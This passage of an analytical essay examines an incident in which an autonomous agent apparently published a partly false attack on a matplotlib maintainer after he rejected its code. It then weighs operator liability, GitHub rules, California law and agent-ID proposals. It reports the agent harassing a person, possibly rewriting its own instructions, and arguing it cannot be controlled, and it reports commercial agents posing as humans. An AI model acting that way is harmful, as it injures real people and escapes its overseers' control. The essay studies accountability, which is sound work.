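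His estimate seems reasonable, but only the messages between the operator and the agent could confirm it. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which may have destroyed those messages. After the Cruise crash, lawyers could at least search the company's documents and interview its staff.

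The personality file, if genuine, contains no instruction to attack anyone. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to "stand down" when it is right, but also not to be "an asshole". The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have added them. An operator who ordered the attack would be much more to blame than a careless one. But even by their own account, the operator let the agent rewrite its own instructions and publish anything it generated about real people.

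### What the maintainers and GitHub could stop

The maintainers could easily deal with the agent inside their own project. They closed the pull request and later locked the thread, as NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports. Shambaugh wrote in the thread that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how the situation developed. A ban would not have removed the attack or kept the agent out of other projects, where it continued to submit code.

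GitHub could have done more because it hosted the agent's account and website. It allows "machine accounts" that only perform automated tasks, but a human must set one up, accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the machine does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. This wording took effect on April 27, 2026, after the incident.

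An AI agent can therefore use GitHub legitimately, but it may not register its own account. The operator said the agent had its own accounts but did not say who created them. If GitHub had found that the agent registered its own account there, it could have closed the account for that reason alone.

The attack itself is harder to fit into the rules. GitHub prohibits excessive automated activity, impersonation and posting other people's personal information without consent. One blog post is not excessive activity, and criticising a maintainer by name doesn't necessarily reveal anything private. GitHub's ban on harassment is a better fit, but moderators would have to decide, as they would if a person had written the post, whether a harsh and partly false complaint about a rejected submission counts as harassment.

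GitHub does not appear to have taken action against the account. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete it, to preserve the public record. This was wise, because the account's activity is the best remaining evidence of how the agent behaved. A platform that wants to stop an agent without destroying evidence can freeze the account and leave its posts visible, perhaps with a warning on the disputed ones.

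Neither the maintainers nor GitHub could switch off the agent itself, which ran on the operator's virtual machine and used AI models from several companies. A model company could have cut the operator off if it had known which customer to look for, so Shambaugh's argument that no central actor can shut such agents down is slightly too strong in this case. But the operator switched between providers, so the agent might have continued with another company's model. An agent that uses an open model on a home computer doesn't need any of these companies.

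Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by February 21 its GitHub profile carried a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely". The agent had kept running for at least six days after the attack.

### Who could have found the operator

On the agent's website, *About MJ Rathbun* introduces Rathbun as a scientific programmer with expertise in five programming languages, but it gives no operator or contact address. GitHub would have had an email address but not necessarily a real name, which is optional for free accounts. The companies that supplied the models and the server may have had payment details. Shambaugh had no right to demand information about the owner from any of these companies.

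He could have gone to court. In the United States, a person can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website to hand over account details. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the case is sound. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the person suing to try to notify the anonymous writer, identify the exact statements in dispute and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the writer's right to anonymity. These requirements protect critics from companies that only want to unmask them, but the process is slow and expensive for a volunteer. Even if the court had granted the order, GitHub might have had only a disposable email address to hand over.

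Shambaugh instead asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. He asked anyone who claimed it to send him a unique key and post the same key on one of the agent's accounts, which could prove that they controlled the agent without requiring their name. He later found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

### No penalty, and a law that needs a defendant

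Shambaugh had told the agent in the thread that "responsibility for an agent's conduct in this community rests on whoever deployed it". There is no sign that the operator was fined, sued or banned. They lost the agent and received some angry comments, but could have started another under a new name the same day.

A related mistake by Ars Technica had a very different result. Its article on the dispute attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. More than 1,300 comments followed. Shambaugh sees this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to lose.

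The agent also argued, in a comment about responsibility, that a boss can retrain or dismiss a worker, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The comment is confused, even about who the operator was, and its argument is wrong because an operator can take away an agent's passwords, rewrite its personality file or switch it off. That is far more control than an employer has over an employee.

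California has tried to stop people from blaming their software in this way. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

If Shambaugh sued the operator for defamation under California law, the operator could not avoid liability by saying that the agent wrote the post on its own, which is roughly the account in the anonymous statement. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the post made false statements of fact that damaged his reputation, and that the operator was at least careless. The claim that he felt insecure might count as opinion, so the invented details would probably give him a better case. The bill still lets the operator argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly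 at fault, but a court might not be very sympathetic, since the operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and reply to people without asking first.

All of this requires a defendant. If nobody can find an agent's operator, a court can't collect damages, and the operator doesn't need the defence that the bill removes. Noam Kolt, a professor of law and computer science, argues more broadly in AI Radar's *AI Agents* that many legal remedies are impractical without the technical means to trace agents to their owners.

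### What an agent ID would contain

*Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, the Institute for Security and Technology's account of a workshop it held, points out that current logs and login systems are designed on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action. Researchers have proposed several ways to link an agent to someone responsible for it.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model of aircraft. Someone dealing with the instance could use its ID to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. In their most detailed version, the company that deploys the system issues the ID.

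An ID of this kind doesn't have to name the user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, treats tying an agent or its actions to a legal person as a separate step, called identity binding. The paper also proposes ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions, which matter when the owner is slow to respond.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add proof of what the user has allowed. They build on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. A service would receive three digital tokens:

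- a user token from an identity provider, such as the company that runs the person's email account
- an agent token that describes the software and its limits
- a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long

Signed requests from some shopping agents can prove which service sent them, but a delegation token also shows that a particular user authorised the agent.

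Suppose GitHub had required all machine accounts to have such an ID in February 2026. This is one way it could have worked for MJ Rathbun.

| Information | What the ID might have held | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for this OpenClaw agent | Everyone |
| Permission | Propose code, comment and publish on one blog until March 31 | GitHub and the maintainers |
| Contact | A forwarding address that hides the operator's own | The maintainers |
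| Legal identity | The operator's name, checked by an identity provider | A court, or GitHub after a serious breach |

On February 11, Shambaugh could have used the forwarding address to ask the operator to remove the post. If the operator had not replied within, say, a day, GitHub could have frozen the account. If Shambaugh had then sued, the court could have ordered the identity provider to disclose the operator's name, without anyone having to trace it through email, server and model companies.

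The forwarding address might not have achieved much, because the operator already knew that people were unhappy about the agent's comments and had only told it to "act more professional". Knowing that a court could learn their name would probably have had more effect on how they supervised the agent and how long they left it running.

The permission token would not have prevented the attack, because the agent was allowed to blog and the same permission covers progress reports and smears. GitHub could require an operator to approve any post that names a person. A careless operator might approve the post without reading it, but could not later deny approving it. An ID would not show whether the operator had ordered the attack, because the evidence for that would be in private messages. Requiring operators to keep those messages for a few months would help, although the operator holding the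 evidence would also be the suspect.

### What commercial agents disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in 2026, shows how far commercial products are from such a system. The researchers examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Most did not by default tell people that they were dealing with an AI. At least six were designed to look like human visitors to websites, as Comet's agent did to Amazon.

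The researchers also found no documented way to stop four products that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automations that users build with n8n. These products may have undocumented stop controls, but an employee who needs one in a hurry may not find it. Even a good stop button is for the agent's user, so Shambaugh could not have pressed one. By contrast, a California police officer can ask Waymo's staff to immobilise a car.

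The index covers products available at the end of 2025, before OpenClaw spread widely. Its sample also favours well-known developers, whom researchers can contact. The figures therefore provide little information about agents that people set up at home, which are probably harder to trace.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

An ID that lets Shambaugh find a careless operator could also let companies track everyone else who uses an agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received those instructions would learn much more about the person than it would from seeing them browse its website. Services that recognise the same agent could also combine what they know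 about its user.

Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, doesn't reject agent IDs but argues that a service often needs less information than it might ask for, because it can check that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave that permission. An airline, for example, needs to know who will travel and that somebody will pay, but not the reason for the trip.

One way to protect privacy is to give an agent a different identifier at each service, so that an airline and a pharmacy can't match their records. OpenID Connect already supports this for people's accounts. However, a website that catches an abusive agent then can't easily warn others about it. A single identifier within GitHub would still have been enough to warn other projects about MJ Rathbun, without reducing the privacy of people who use agents elsewhere.

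Flanagan also reports that engineers at an IETF meeting in November 2026 discussed whether an identifier should refer to software or to one running copy of it. If MJ Rathbun had created a second agent to write its blog, an ID for OpenClaw would not have helped identify either agent. An ID for each copy would have helped, but only if the second agent's ID could be traced to the same operator.

People have also long written software under false names, some to avoid harassment and others because their governments might punish them for their work. An agent can help them write in a language they don't speak well. They may not trust an identity provider to keep their names secret, because thieves could steal its records or a government could demand them.

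This problem would be smaller if the requirement applied only to agents that publish or spend money without a person's approval. Someone who uses an AI tool to draft a post and then publishes it themselves would not need an ID. This limit seems fair, because a person who lets software publish unread text about others creates a risk that an ordinary anonymous writer doesn't. A dissident who needs a fully autonomous agent would still lose some protection, so courts should apply something like the *Dendrite* test before ordering an identity provider to reveal a name.

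### Agents that run on private computers

Self-hosted agents are the hardest practical problem. Chan, Kolt and colleagues can ask a company that deploys an AI system to issue an ID, but people who run OpenClaw deploy it themselves. Shambaugh says people have already installed this kind of software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. The makers of OpenClaw could add an ID to the next version, but anyone who objected could remove it or keep using the old one.

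The usual reply is that websites can enforce the rule even if software makers can't. GitHub could let agents with a valid ID propose code to any project, and limit those without one to their own pages. Maintainers could also refuse all unidentified agents. Most operators want their agents to be useful, so many would accept an ID in return for better access. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who says they wanted it to contribute to scientific projects, might have accepted one too.

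But this works only if the website can recognise an agent. An operator who doesn't want an ID can give the agent an ordinary account and tell it to behave like a person, just as a drone pilot can switch off Remote ID. GitHub requires little more than an email address to open an account, and an agent can write code and comments that look human. To prevent this, GitHub would have to check that every new user is a person, which would burden millions of people who have never run an agent.

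Such a check need not reveal a name. A trusted organisation could confirm once that someone is a real person and give them a credential that proves only this. An operator could still lend the credential to an agent. But if each person could get only one, GitHub could suspend it after serious abuse, and the operator could not return just by choosing another username. However, people without identity documents might be unable to get a credential, and having one wrongly suspended would be much more serious than losing a single account.

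For a project like matplotlib, a lighter rule is probably enough for now. Maintainers can let newcomers propose small changes under any name and ask for stronger proof before giving them more access. Matplotlib already asks contributors to show that they understand their code, which discourages careless operators, though a capable agent could pass that test. The lighter rule would protect the project's code, but it would not stop an agent from publishing an attack on a maintainer who rejected its contribution.
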